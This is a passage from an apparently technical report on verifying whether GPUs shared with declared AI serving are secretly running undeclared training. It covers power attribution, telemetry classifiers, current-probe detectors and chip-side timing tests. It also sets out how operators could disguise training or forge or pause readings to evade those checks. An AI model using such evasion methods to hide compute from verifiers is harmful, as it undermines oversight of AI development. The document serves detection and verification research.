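The power reading can also be slow. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, the reading is an average over one second. The study therefore used the chip's cumulative energy counter to measure half-second runs of individual kernels.

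### Why watts don't add up

The simplest way to divide the power reading is to give each instance a share in proportion to its activity. The IBM researchers tested this method and found two obstacles.

The first obstacle is that the same amount of activity can take very different amounts of power. In tests of ten versions of a matrix multiplication, from naive to highly optimized, the naive version kept the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units active only 1 to 5 percent of the time but drew 60 to 120 watts. The most optimized versions reached 80 percent activity and drew up to 200 watts. Between the upper ends of these ranges, activity rose sixteenfold while power less than doubled, so a verifier can't convert activity into watts at a fixed rate without knowing what code is running.

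The second obstacle is that two workloads running together can draw less power than the sum of what each draws alone. The researchers ran one program on the 32-bit units and another on the 64-bit units, keeping all the data on the chip so that memory traffic wouldn't affect the result. When each program ran alone, power rose linearly with activity. When both ran together, the chip drew much less power than the sum of the two lines. The gap was smaller when both programs used the same kind of unit.

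The paper doesn't establish a physical cause. Some circuits, such as those that distribute the clock signal, have to run whether the chip is running one program or two, and this is probably part of the cause. Throttling at the power limit can have the same effect.

This matters to a verifier who wants to subtract the power of declared work from the total. Suppose declared serving adds 100 watts to the chip's idle power when it runs alone, and undeclared training would add 150. If the two together add only 220, the subtraction leaves 120 watts for training, and the verifier would underestimate the hidden job's power by a fifth.

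### Estimating each instance's power

The IBM method first separates idle power from active power, which is everything above the idle level. An 80 GB A100 draws about 85 watts when idle at normal clock speeds and 400 to 450 watts at its peak. Because no program causes the idle power, the method divides it among the instances that have work, in proportion to their size. If a 2g and a 3g instance are in use, the 2g instance gets two fifths of the idle power and the 3g instance gets three fifths.

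Active power requires a statistical model. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the power of an undivided GPU from its DCGM metrics, using a range of known workloads.
2. Convert each instance's metrics to the scale of the whole chip. DCGM reports activity relative to the instance's own capacity, so the researchers multiply it by k/n, where k is the instance's number of SM slices and n is the total for all instances.
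3. Use the model to predict what the chip would draw if only that instance were working, then subtract the idle power.
4. Scale the results so that they add up to the measured active power.

The conversion in the second step is approximate. If an operator has assigned only five of the seven SM slices, dividing by five overstates an instance's activity relative to the whole chip. The conversion uses the same factor for memory activity, although a 3g instance has half the chip's memory bandwidth. Both simplifications could add to the model's error.

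The scaling rule in the fourth step is

P′ₖ = (Pₖ / Σ Pᵢ) × P_GPU

where Pₖ is the estimated active power of instance k, Σ Pᵢ is the sum of the estimates for all instances, and P_GPU is the chip's measured active power.

Suppose the chip draws 285 watts, of which 85 are idle power, and the model estimates 100 watts of active power for a 2g instance and 180 for a 3g instance. The estimates add up to 280 watts, but the measured active power is 200, so the rule multiplies each estimate by 200/280, or about 0.71.

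| | 2g instance | 3g instance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated active power | 100 W | 180 W | 280 W |
| Active power after scaling | 71 W | 129 W | 200 W |
| Share of idle power | 34 W | 51 W | 85 W |
| Attributed power | 105 W | 180 W | 285 W |

Actual estimates were also far too high when IBM's Granite-3B language model ran in a 2g instance and Llama-7B ran in a 3g instance. Before scaling, the sum of the two predictions differed from the measured power by about 40 percent on average. Even when both instances were idle, the sum was about 70 watts too high, because the power model was inaccurate at low activity.

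The models' accuracy depended heavily on their training data. They did well on workloads similar to those they were trained on, and one trained on Granite also worked for Llama. Models trained on language-model inference did much worse on plain matrix multiplication, where a linear model's error often exceeded 90 percent. A model trained on all the workloads together did best. A verifier looking for undeclared work can't rely on such broad training, because that work may not resemble anything in the training data.

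### Testing a split that nobody can measure

The 40 percent error is in the total. No sensor measures a single instance, so the researchers couldn't calculate the error in either instance's share. Scaling eliminates the error in the total by construction, but the split between the instances may still be wrong.

The researchers instead tested whether an instance's attributed power stayed the same when only its neighbors' work changed. It didn't when they used a model of the undivided GPU. In a test with three instances, the power attributed to the 2g instance rose when the 3g instance started work, even after scaling.

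The researchers got steadier results by training a new model while the instances were running. This model receives each instance's metrics as separate inputs, so it can learn that a given level of activity takes more power in one instance than in another. It still learns to predict the whole chip's power, which is the only figure available to check against. To estimate one instance's power, they set the other instances' metrics to zero, subtract the idle power from the model's prediction, and scale the result as before.

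With these separate inputs, the unscaled estimates came much closer to the measured total, and the 2g instance's share barely changed when its neighbor started. The paper shows the improvement in graphs, without giving a percentage. Training the slowest of the four model types tested takes under two seconds, but the method first needs data from the running workloads. The researchers therefore recommend it for emissions reports, which can wait, not for live monitoring.

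A stable share isn't necessarily correct, because a method that always gave the 2g instance 20 watts too much would pass the same test. Fitting the model also requires periods when the instances' activity changes independently. If two instances always become busy together, many different splits fit the data equally well.

Fitting the model on the running chip also creates a problem for a verifier, because undeclared training may already be running in an instance. The model would then include that training's power in the instance's normal power, and it could predict the total accurately, with no error to reveal the training.

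### Later work on shared power

When power isn't additive, even a perfect sensor on each program wouldn't settle how to divide what the programs save by running together. Several later studies use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. For two instances A and B, the active power assigned to A is

φ_A = ½ [P(A) + P(A and B) − P(B)]

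Suppose the 2g instance in the earlier example adds 80 watts when it works alone, the 3g instance adds 140, and together they add 200. The 2g instance adds 80 watts if it starts first and 60 if second, so its share is the average, 70 watts. The 3g instance gets the remaining 130. The scaled estimates of 71 and 129 watts would be very close, but the verifier could only know that after running each instance alone.

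*JouleShare* (2026) applies the rule to requests that a serving engine processes in one batch. For each group of eight requests, the researchers measured every possible combination on an NVIDIA A800, which took 255 runs. They used the results to evaluate rules that need fewer runs, and found that dividing energy in proportion to token count gave substantially different shares.

An operator could make the same measurements for a few declared instances by pausing them in turn. But the Shapley shares also add up to the total, so if undeclared work runs throughout, the declared instances' shares will include its power.

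Newer power and energy estimates are still hard to validate. *GreenPipe* (2026) estimates the power of individual containers, which are isolated software environments that share a computer. Its researchers couldn't check the estimates because their meter measured only the whole machine. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) estimates each job's GPU energy from the SM utilization of its process. Its estimates were close to the GPU's own energy reading, apart from some underestimates after idle periods, but the comparison used jobs that had the GPU to themselves.

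Power attribution under MPS appears to be untested. The IBM researchers expect their approach to work for MPS and time-slicing with minimal changes, but they evaluated it only on MIG. The changes may be larger than they suggest, because the method needs separate activity metrics for each workload. DCGM doesn't provide these metrics for individual processes, and NVML attributes all MPS clients' activity to the MPS server.

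### Undeclared work in the total

Scaling is reasonable for billing, where the provider knows every instance and only has to divide the total fairly. For verification, it can hide the power drawn by an unlisted instance, because it assigns all the measured power to the instances on the verifier's list.

Suppose the chip in the worked example also has an undeclared 1g instance, which adds 40 watts of active power. The meter now reads 325 watts, so the active power is 240 watts. The verifier still estimates 100 and 180 watts for the two declared instances, but now scales those estimates to 86 and 154. This assigns all 40 extra watts to the declared instances and leaves no power unexplained.

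The verifier would do better to keep the difference between the measured active power and the unscaled estimates. In this example, that difference rises from −80 to −40 watts when the undeclared instance starts. The verifier could notice the change if the model's error were steady, but in IBM's tests the error varied with the load. A single reading wouldn't reveal the instance, because the estimates exceed the measurement whether or not it is running.

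Activity counters avoid much of this problem because they don't depend on a power model. A MIG instance has its own SMs, so work in one instance can't raise the SM or tensor activity that DCGM reports for another. An error in the power model, however, can attribute one instance's watts to another.

A verifier can also use the activity metrics to look for an undeclared instance. DCGM's figure for the whole chip should equal the sum of its instances' activity, each weighted by its share of the SMs that MIG can assign. In NVIDIA's example, a 40 GB A100 has two 3g instances with 42 SMs each, out of 98 that MIG can assign. Both are 98.6 percent active, so the whole chip should be 84/98 × 98.6, or 84.5 percent, active, which matches DCGM's reading. If the declared instances accounted for much less than the whole-chip figure, the verifier would have reason to look for another.

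This check may not work on every system. In *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes an H100 with four instances that together had 124 of its 132 SMs. Each instance was at least 98 percent active, so DCGM should have shown about 93 percent activity for the whole chip, but it showed 42 percent. The whole-chip reading for tensor activity was much closer, at 88 percent when the instances implied about 83. A verifier would first have to run known work on the same chip and driver version to learn which figures to trust.

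When training runs inside a declared instance, its activity already appears in that instance's counters, so the problem is instead to distinguish it from serving. Attributing power to the instance would only show that it uses a lot of electricity. Tensor activity is a better clue to the kind of work. In the tests of CTRL, the reinforcement-learning system, tensor activity rose about fivefold when training ran beside answer generation. A similar rise in a service that mostly decodes would need explaining, unless customers were also sending more or longer prompts.

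Whoever controls DCGM can also interrupt these readings by pausing its activity metrics, which leaves blanks for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors. NVIDIA recommends doing this before using its detailed performance-analysis tools, which can need the same counters, so a gap may have an innocent explanation. The running totals of active cycles could help a verifier work out how active the chip was during a gap, if they keep counting during the pause and the owner hasn't altered the software that reports them.

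## Classifying a chip's work from its built-in counters

Even if a verifier could divide the power reading correctly among programs, it would learn only how much electricity each one uses. To find training, it also has to work out what kind of computation each program is running. Rahman and Tajdari tried to do this from built-in counters alone. Their classifier labels short stretches of telemetry as training or something else, and it is accurate on most workloads, including many they deliberately disguised. Its accuracy on a chip divided by MIG or shared under MPS is unknown, because they didn't test it on one.

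### Nine signals, once a second

The classifier uses nine NVML signals: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the SMs and the memory, and PCIe traffic in each direction. These signals contain no weights, prompts or training data, but they miss much of the chip's activity. For example, NVIDIA defines the PCIe figures as the throughput over the past 20 milliseconds, so one reading a second covers only 2 percent of the time.

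The data come from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and total about 117 GPU-hours. The chip trained a model in 867 of the runs, and the training was disguised in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle chips.

Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 features for each window of 5 to 60 seconds. Most are simple statistics of one signal, such as its average or spread. Others describe changes over time, such as whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree puts the features through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip is training. A verifier can choose how high the probability must be to raise an alarm.

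The changes over time matter because a chip's average load doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference. In tests on an H100, about 35 percent of 286 inference configurations fell within training's range of arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs per byte of memory traffic. Prefill in 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly.

One reading a second is too slow to follow most training steps, though. Such readings can't resolve a regular cycle shorter than two seconds, and the training steps in the earlier timelines took 68 to 160 milliseconds. For steps that short, the classifier has to rely on slower changes or on how steady the readings are.

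### Familiar and unfamiliar disguises

Across the corpus, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate with 30-second windows. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others as training. That false-alarm rate would be a burden in continuous monitoring. The windows started 15 seconds apart, so a chip that never runs training would trigger about seven false alarms an hour if the errors were evenly spread. If they cluster on certain workloads, honest operators running those workloads would face many more.

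The classifier remained accurate on undisguised runs from a GPU model it had not been fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to eight models and tested it on such runs from the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent.

Rahman and Tajdari developed the disguises over five rounds, inventing ways to hide training and then refitting the classifier to catch them. The 20 resulting families of disguise include manipulating utilization, reducing memory use, imitating other workloads, passing training off as inference and spreading it across several GPUs. In the last round, the evader had white-box access, meaning full knowledge of how the existing classifier worked.

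The researchers simulated unanticipated disguises by leaving one family of disguises out of the classifier's training data and then testing the classifier on that family. Average detection was 95.2 percent for the 18 families designed without white-box access and 92.2 percent for all 20. The classifier detected training on several GPUs most reliably, at 99.6 percent or more, but detected the two white-box families only 43 and 87 percent of the time. When its training data included examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100 percent of the time.

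The 98.2 percent figure is the accuracy over the whole corpus, where the classifier could learn from other runs with the same disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite it as the average for unseen disguises. Accuracy on unseen disguises also varied widely. It fell below 90 percent for five of the 20 families, and training that kept utilization low was detected only 59 percent of the time, even without white-box access.

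### Runs that mixed training with inference

Several families combined training with inference, making them the study's closest cases to co-location. The table compares a baseline classifier, fitted only to undisguised work, with one fitted to every disguise except the one in that row. "Online learning" means a model keeps training while it is in use.

| Type of mixed run | Detected by the baseline classifier | Detected when held out |
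|---|---|---|
| Training interleaved with other work | 34–36% | 100% |
| Online learning | 57% | 100% |
| Training diluted with inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| Online learning on several GPUs | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted training on several GPUs | 72–94% | 99.6–100% |
| White-box diluted full fine-tuning | Not tested | 87% |
| White-box diluted LoRA | Not tested | 43% |

These results suggest that mixing inference with training isn't enough to hide the training, provided the verifier has examples of similar mixtures. They are weaker evidence about two separate programs sharing a chip, because the mixed runs alternate between training and inference instead of running both at once, and neither the paper nor its appendix mentions MIG or MPS.

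The declared work was also simpler than a commercial service. Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't cover serving many users at once, though an operator would most likely declare that kind of work. Traffic from many users makes power and utilization rise and fall unpredictably, which could hide the patterns the classifier uses or cause more false alarms. Their disguises also used PyTorch without custom GPU kernels, so they didn't test schedulers such as Orion and Tally, which control when individual kernels run.

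The held-out tests may be easier than detecting a truly new method, because the data still included families similar to each one left out. With diluted training left out, for example, the classifier could still learn from online learning and from white-box versions of dilution. MPS, by contrast, would produce overlapping work unlike anything in the corpus. The obvious remedy is to record training and serving on the same chip under each sharing method and refit the classifier, since it detected every disguise it had examples of.

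Rahman and Tajdari argue that the expense of hiding training also helps the verifier. Diluting training with inference or adding idle time slows it down, which they consider too expensive for a developer of the largest models. The argument is convincing if the extra inference is only padding. But if it serves paying customers, the operator would have run it anyway, and the hidden training uses capacity that was already going to waste. The only added expense then comes from slower training and perhaps slower replies.

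### The inputs that a partitioned chip lacks

NVML can't report GPU or memory utilization on a chip partitioned with MIG, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, so the classifier loses two of its nine signals. At least 34 of its 166 features depend on those two signals: 13 statistics for each signal, five comparisons of utilization with its earlier values, and three others, such as the ratio of power to utilization.

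The chip's total memory use can be missing too. A readout from a partitioned A100, posted on NVIDIA's developer forum in 2024, shows "N/A" for the whole chip's memory but gives a figure for each instance, so a verifier could add those figures up.

Filling the gaps with zeros would be a mistake, because zero utilization normally means an idle chip. The verifier would have to refit the classifier without those features, and Rahman and Tajdari don't report how accurate it would then be. Power, temperature and clock speeds would remain, but they describe all the instances together. DCGM's activity metrics might be a good replacement, since they are available for each instance. Rahman and Tajdari mention tensor-core activity as a promising addition but didn't use it.

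Under time-slicing or MPS, all nine signals are still available, but they combine the activity of every program on the chip. This could be a problem for the version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari deploy. It uses one forest to separate AI from other work and a second to separate training from inference. The second forest ignores the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so that it doesn't depend on what is typical of a particular GPU or model.

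On a shared chip, the average power draw may be the best clue. In the earlier MPS example, power draw averaged 645 watts, which was suspiciously high for serving, but it hardly changed from one second to the next. A classifier that looks only at changes would have little evidence to use.

Another group of features measures how memory use grows during the first 30 seconds of a run. These features work when each recording starts with a new job. If a chip has been serving customers for weeks, the verifier wouldn't know which 30 seconds to examine.

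### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to disguise other signals, because an operator can change when the backward pass uses energy but can't avoid using it. They estimate that training uses three times as much energy per token as inference.

The estimate identifies training only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip served. Suppose serving a token takes e joules above the chip's idle energy, and training on a token takes 3e. If the chip serves N_s tokens and trains on N_t, its total energy above idle is

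E = e(N_s + 3N_t)

The verifier measures only E, so without a count of served tokens, a high total could come from training or from more serving. The classifier doesn't receive token counts, so its energy feature reflects the energy the chip used, not energy per token.

The researchers also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centers in which inference drew less power than training. That difference helps a verifier only when each chip runs just one of the two.

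A token count alone wouldn't be enough either, because e isn't constant. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) lists prompt length, batching, numerical precision and reuse of cached text among the factors that change the energy per token. Batching alone can change it by far more than the threefold difference between training and serving. In tests reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an H100 used 43 to 47 times less energy per generated token when it processed 64 requests together than when it processed one at a time.

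This can reverse the comparison, as a calculation with the round numbers from the earlier timelines shows. An H100 drawing 400 watts for a 5-millisecond decode step with an eight-billion-parameter model uses 2 joules. If only one customer is waiting, the step produces one token, which takes all 2 joules. With 32 customers in the batch, each token takes about 0.06 joules, ignoring the extra cache reads. Training a model of the same size at 650 watts and 400 trillion FLOPs a second takes about 0.08 joules per token. That is slightly more than a token from a well-filled batch, but only a twenty-fifth as much as a token for a lone customer.

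Prompt and output tokens need separate counts as well. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports about 1.72 joules for each additional output token in its tests, while prefill added very little to the total. *The Cost of Context* (2026) attributes the difference to duration, since prefill draws high power but finishes quickly, while decode draws less power over many steps.

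Energy use is quite predictable when enough is known about the work. *TokenJoule* (2026) presents a model that predicted the energy of 84 inference runs on a single A100 with an average error of 3.4 percent, and of 43 training runs with an error of 4.4 percent. The batch sizes and sequence lengths were known, and the models being run had 1 to 13 billion parameters. A verifier with equally complete records could calculate how much energy the declared serving should have used and look for an excess. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) sets up its energy test this way, taking the amount of declared computation as known.

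The energy argument therefore requires trustworthy records of requests as well as a trustworthy meter. A cloud provider might get the records from its own network or billing systems, but an outside verifier would usually get them from the operator, who could hide training by overstating how much the chip served.

### Whether the readings are genuine

Unlike a cloud tenant, an owner that runs its own chips controls the software that reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could report made-up values, or replay readings from permitted work while the chip trains. No improvement to the classifier would help, because its input would look normal.

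Rahman and Tajdari accept this and make their results for hardware owners conditional on three protections. The monitoring program must get the counters through a route the owner can't alter, such as protected firmware on the GPU. The chip must sign each set of readings with a key built into the hardware, and each signature must include a fresh random number from the verifier so the owner can't replay old readings. The monitoring program must also be protected, or the owner could substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference.

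Current chips don't offer all this. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and someone with privileged access to the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. They also doubt that existing secure hardware would solve this. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks.

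An independent power meter can partly check the GPU's reported power. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with NVML's. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt reported by NVML corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts. Such a comparison could expose only large forgeries. The comparison also revealed activity that the GPU's counters miss. Some disguises kept the CPU so busy that parts other than the GPU accounted for 180 to 230 watts at the wall, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads.

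Signed readings would prevent forgery, but on a shared chip they would still combine the activity of several programs.

### Timing and memory tests on the chip

Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted, so they replace the counters with timed test programs whose answers the verifier can check. They built three timing tests and one memory test.

One timing test is a puzzle like those used in cryptocurrency mining. The chip has to find an input x whose hash, a scrambled number computed from x, falls below a target. It can only guess, so the time needed is random and follows an exponential distribution with rate

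λ = Rp

where R is the number of guesses per second and p is the chance that a guess succeeds. A neighboring program lowers R and lengthens the average time. Because individual times vary so much, the verifier needs many of them. The relative uncertainty of an average over n puzzles is 1/√n, or 22 percent for 20 puzzles. Detecting a 10 percent slowdown with reasonable confidence would take about 400.

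The delay test has much steadier timing. The chip repeatedly squares a large number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² mod N

Each step depends on the result of the one before, so spreading a sequence over more SMs doesn't finish it sooner. The GPU is fully loaded by running many independent sequences at once. This work uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units and takes longer when another job on the chip needs them too.

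The third timing test makes the chip multiply large matrices, which keeps the tensor cores busy. The verifier can check the answer with far less arithmetic than the multiplication takes. If the chip returns C as the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, apart from rounding errors. With exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most about 3 percent of the time.

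The memory test detects whether something has displaced data that the verifier placed on the GPU. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that can't be compressed. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the data. If the data have moved to the server's main memory, the chip has to fetch them over the slower PCIe link. With 60 GB of data on an H100, this delayed the hash by more than 350 milliseconds.

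| Test | What it competes for | GPU tested beside language models | Effect on serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Memory bandwidth and computing power | T4 | Continuous load slows serving |
| Repeated squaring | Ordinary arithmetic units | T4 | Continuous load slows serving |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | H100 | Continuous load slows serving |
| Data in GPU memory | Memory capacity | H100 | Takes up memory but barely slows serving |

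Monfared and colleagues ran each test beside language models running inference. The hash puzzle slowed moderately beside TinyLlama, which used about 2 GB of memory, and more beside a seven-billion-parameter model that used 9 GB. The matrix test also slowed more beside larger models. In the memory test, a 72-billion-parameter model took up so much memory that part of the verifier's data moved off the chip, and the response time rose visibly.

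These slowdowns show that the chip is busy, which a verifier already expects if the operator has declared a serving job. To find training, the verifier would have to know how much the declared requests should slow each test. Comparing the tests might help, because training uses the tensor cores heavily and decode uses them little. A large delay in the matrix test would therefore be surprising on a chip that should mostly be decoding. But prefill would cause a similar delay, and the researchers didn't run any of the tests alongside training.

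The memory test may be more useful for co-location, because it can leave too little space for an undeclared job. If declared serving on an 80 GB H100 needs 36 GB and the verifier's data take up another 40 GB, only 4 GB remain. Full fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB, so it would have to displace either the verifier's data or part of the serving job. A small LoRA job inside the serving engine could still fit, since DeltaServe's saved activations, adapter and optimizer data take less than 0.3 GB. The test uses little power, but it takes up 40 GB that the operator could otherwise use to serve more customers.

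The timing tests have to run continuously to follow a chip's activity, which raises power use and reduces the number of tokens the chip can serve. They would also change the power and utilization readings that a classifier uses, so a verifier who combined the two methods would have to correct for this.

Monfared and colleagues don't set thresholds for what counts as a suspicious delay, and they don't measure how often the tests would miss activity or raise false alarms. Their proposed hardware fingerprint, based on small rounding differences, can identify a GPU model but not an individual chip. An idle GPU of the same model could therefore return the correct answer on time while the declared one is busy.

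## Checking the supply current of a shared H200 against declared work

Unlike a GPU's built-in counters, a current sensor on its power cable can follow changes within a single training step, and the chip's owner can't forge its readings through software. Gargiulo and Kulp used such a sensor on an NVIDIA H200 running one program at a time. Kimpson did the same but also ran training and serving as two processes on the same chip, which makes that study the most direct test so far of whether telemetry can reveal training on a shared GPU.

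### What a current probe records

The GPU's built-in power sensor shows the broad pattern of AI work. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used it to record 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, taking a reading every 100 milliseconds. In training, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one.

Serving can also make power rise and fall at regular intervals, so a regular cycle alone does not prove that training is running. If a fixed number of requests is always in progress and the answers have similar lengths, the requests finish and restart together, which produces the cycle.

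Wang and colleagues caution that these sensors can't resolve changes shorter than 100 milliseconds, and that on the A100 and H100 they measure only part of the time. In the earlier timelines, a training step took 68 milliseconds when training ran alone, so a whole step could pass between two readings.

Both probe studies used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and responds to changes in the current. The coil barely registers changes slower than about 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure average power. Slower changes in the chip's activity still show up, because the rapid fluctuations in current grow and shrink as the work changes. The studies measured the size of these fluctuations over successive 2-millisecond frames, producing a curve called the envelope.

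This kind of probe wouldn't record average power. That matters on a shared chip because high average power was the best clue to the training in the earlier MPS example.

### The electrical signature of the optimizer update

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 traces of ordinary work, each 5 seconds long and sampled about 10 million times a second. The traces cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that processes several batches before each update. They also cover 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting and copying data.

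Their classifier uses 30 features of each trace, none of which depends on the size of the current. 22 features describe how the fluctuations in current are spread across high and low frequencies, and the other eight describe how the envelope changes over time. Like the version that Rahman and Tajdari deploy, the classifier has two stages. One separates AI from other work, and the other separates training from inference. The classifier identified the type of work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of the fitting.

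The probe doesn't need to be this fast. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with the data reduced to 38,000 samples a second. Almost all the signal is below 20,000 Hz, and the phases of training differ most below 200 Hz.

The optimizer update is the most recognizable phase. The current fluctuates less during it than during the forward and backward passes, and more of the fluctuation is at low frequencies.

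But the update need not be a separate phase. *FORGE* (2026) reduces the memory that training needs by performing the update piece by piece during the backward pass, which avoids storing the gradients. Training this way might not produce the usual quiet period. A verifier would therefore need recordings of the training methods now in use, rather than a single example of an update.

The inference in these tests was also narrower than a real service, with forward passes like those in prefill but no decode. This made the comparison demanding in one respect, because prefill closely resembles training's forward pass. But the tests don't show how well the classifier would separate the optimizer update from decode, both of which are limited by memory bandwidth.

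### Disguised training and a search for the update

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways: breaking up the optimizer update, throttling, diluting full fine-tuning with inference, and diluting LoRA with inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the ordinary traces and the other three disguises. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the traces for every disguise except diluted LoRA, where detection ranged from 48 to 88 percent across the tests.

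Rahman and Tajdari also found diluted LoRA the hardest disguise to detect from built-in counters. In the supply current traces, the LoRA update took up only about 1 percent of each 5-second trace. Features that summarize the whole trace hardly change when so little of it is unusual.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It measures the depth of the quietest moment in the trace:

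depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope / median of the envelope)

The rule uses an envelope calculated over half-millisecond frames. For example, if the envelope's median is 10 units and its lowest 20-millisecond average is 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which is typical of the diluted LoRA traces. The rule changes the label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across versions of the classifier. To exclude ordinary pauses, the rule also requires more than half of the signal during the dip to lie below 10 kHz, because high-frequency noise dominates when the chip is idle.

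This rule raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98 percent. The researchers chose the thresholds so that the rule would add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they calibrated it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another.

The rule is good evidence that a short update can remain visible in a long stretch of inference, but in these traces the inference stopped while the update ran. The researchers didn't test whether the dip would still appear if another program kept working during the update, as it could under MPS.

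### Recording what the declared work looks like

Both versions of the classifier, like the one based on built-in counters, need examples of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the default approach and proposes an alternative in which inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are running permitted work, and record the chips' activity. Later they check whether the activity still matches the recording, so they don't need to know what prohibited work looks like.

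This makes undeclared training harder to hide, because it would have to look like a particular declared job rather than just look unlike training. It also protects confidential data. A model should produce much the same readings whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record it with harmless questions and stay away while it handles sensitive ones. Scher and Thiergart expected the approach to be feasible within two years, but left open how stable the readings would be and how finely a verifier would have to define each workload.

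Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, use a similar comparison to protect GPU programs against attackers. They compare a program's performance counters with trusted recordings of the same program. They warn that one recording of a whole program is a fragile reference, because other work on the GPU distorts the signals and shifts them in time. Their system inserts small marker functions that divide the program into short segments, and it compares each segment separately.

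That solution suits an owner who wants to protect its own software, but a verifier who distrusts the owner can't rely on markers the owner inserts or counters the owner controls. Kimpson avoids the alignment problem by comparing statistics of 5-second windows instead of matching recordings moment by moment.

### Training as a second process

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 over 62 runs, at about 200,000 samples a second. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The hidden training took five forms: time slots alternating with inference, a second process beside inference, irregular timing, padding, and a lower power limit.

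In the second-process tests, training and inference both stayed on the chip while the driver time-sliced them. Training had a target share of 25, 50 or 75 percent, with one run of about 14 minutes at each share. To hold the 25 and 75 percent shares, one process paused between steps. Neither process paused at 50 percent, so this run, which Kimpson calls unthrottled, is the closest of the three to what the driver would do with two busy programs.

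The detector is an isolation forest, a statistical method for finding unusual data. Each of its 500 trees picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value, then repeats this within each part. An unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. The forest turns the average number of splits into a score, which is higher for more unusual windows.

Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of declared work: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idling. The 25 features are similar to those that Gargiulo and Kulp used. Another 340 windows, half decode and half idle, came from a different day and determined the threshold:

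τ = Q₀.₉₅{s(x)}

Here s(x) is the score of window x, and Q₀.₉₅ is the value that 95 percent of the scores don't exceed. The threshold came to 0.629, and the detector flags any window that scores higher.

The detector flagged every co-located window at all three training shares, and at least 99.9 percent of the windows for each of the other four kinds of hidden training. Neither the fit nor the threshold used any recordings of training. On a separate test day, the detector wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows.

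These results show that an external sensor can distinguish time-sliced training from declared serving, at least on this chip and with this model. But the switching between programs, rather than the training itself, might have made the windows unusual, because the chip didn't switch programs in any of the declared recordings. If so, two declared serving programs that took turns on the chip could also raise an alarm until the verifier recorded them together, though Kimpson didn't test that case.

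The co-located runs also came from the data used to develop the method. The detector wasn't fitted to them, but Kimpson had measured its performance on them before scoring the test day. A new set of co-located runs, recorded after the method was finalized, would be stronger evidence.

### A day of continuous monitoring

A verifier watching a chip for days needs alarms that are prompt and rarely false. Kimpson tested the detector's alarms by running it over the whole test day, with a new 5-second window starting every second. An alarm began when the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows and ended after five unflagged windows in a row.

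The test day contained 192 episodes of training within declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step. In these episodes training alternated with inference in time slots, so they do not test the case of two processes sharing the chip.

In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when training started. Kimpson counted these episodes as detected because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes in those runs. The delay is based only on the episodes that set off a new alarm. None of the changes Kimpson tried to the threshold or to the number of flagged windows needed for an alarm caused the monitor to miss an episode.

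The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, were decode, and the monitor raised no alarm during them. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the highest rate that is still consistent with none in that time, at 95 percent confidence, is

−ln(0.05) / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 per hour

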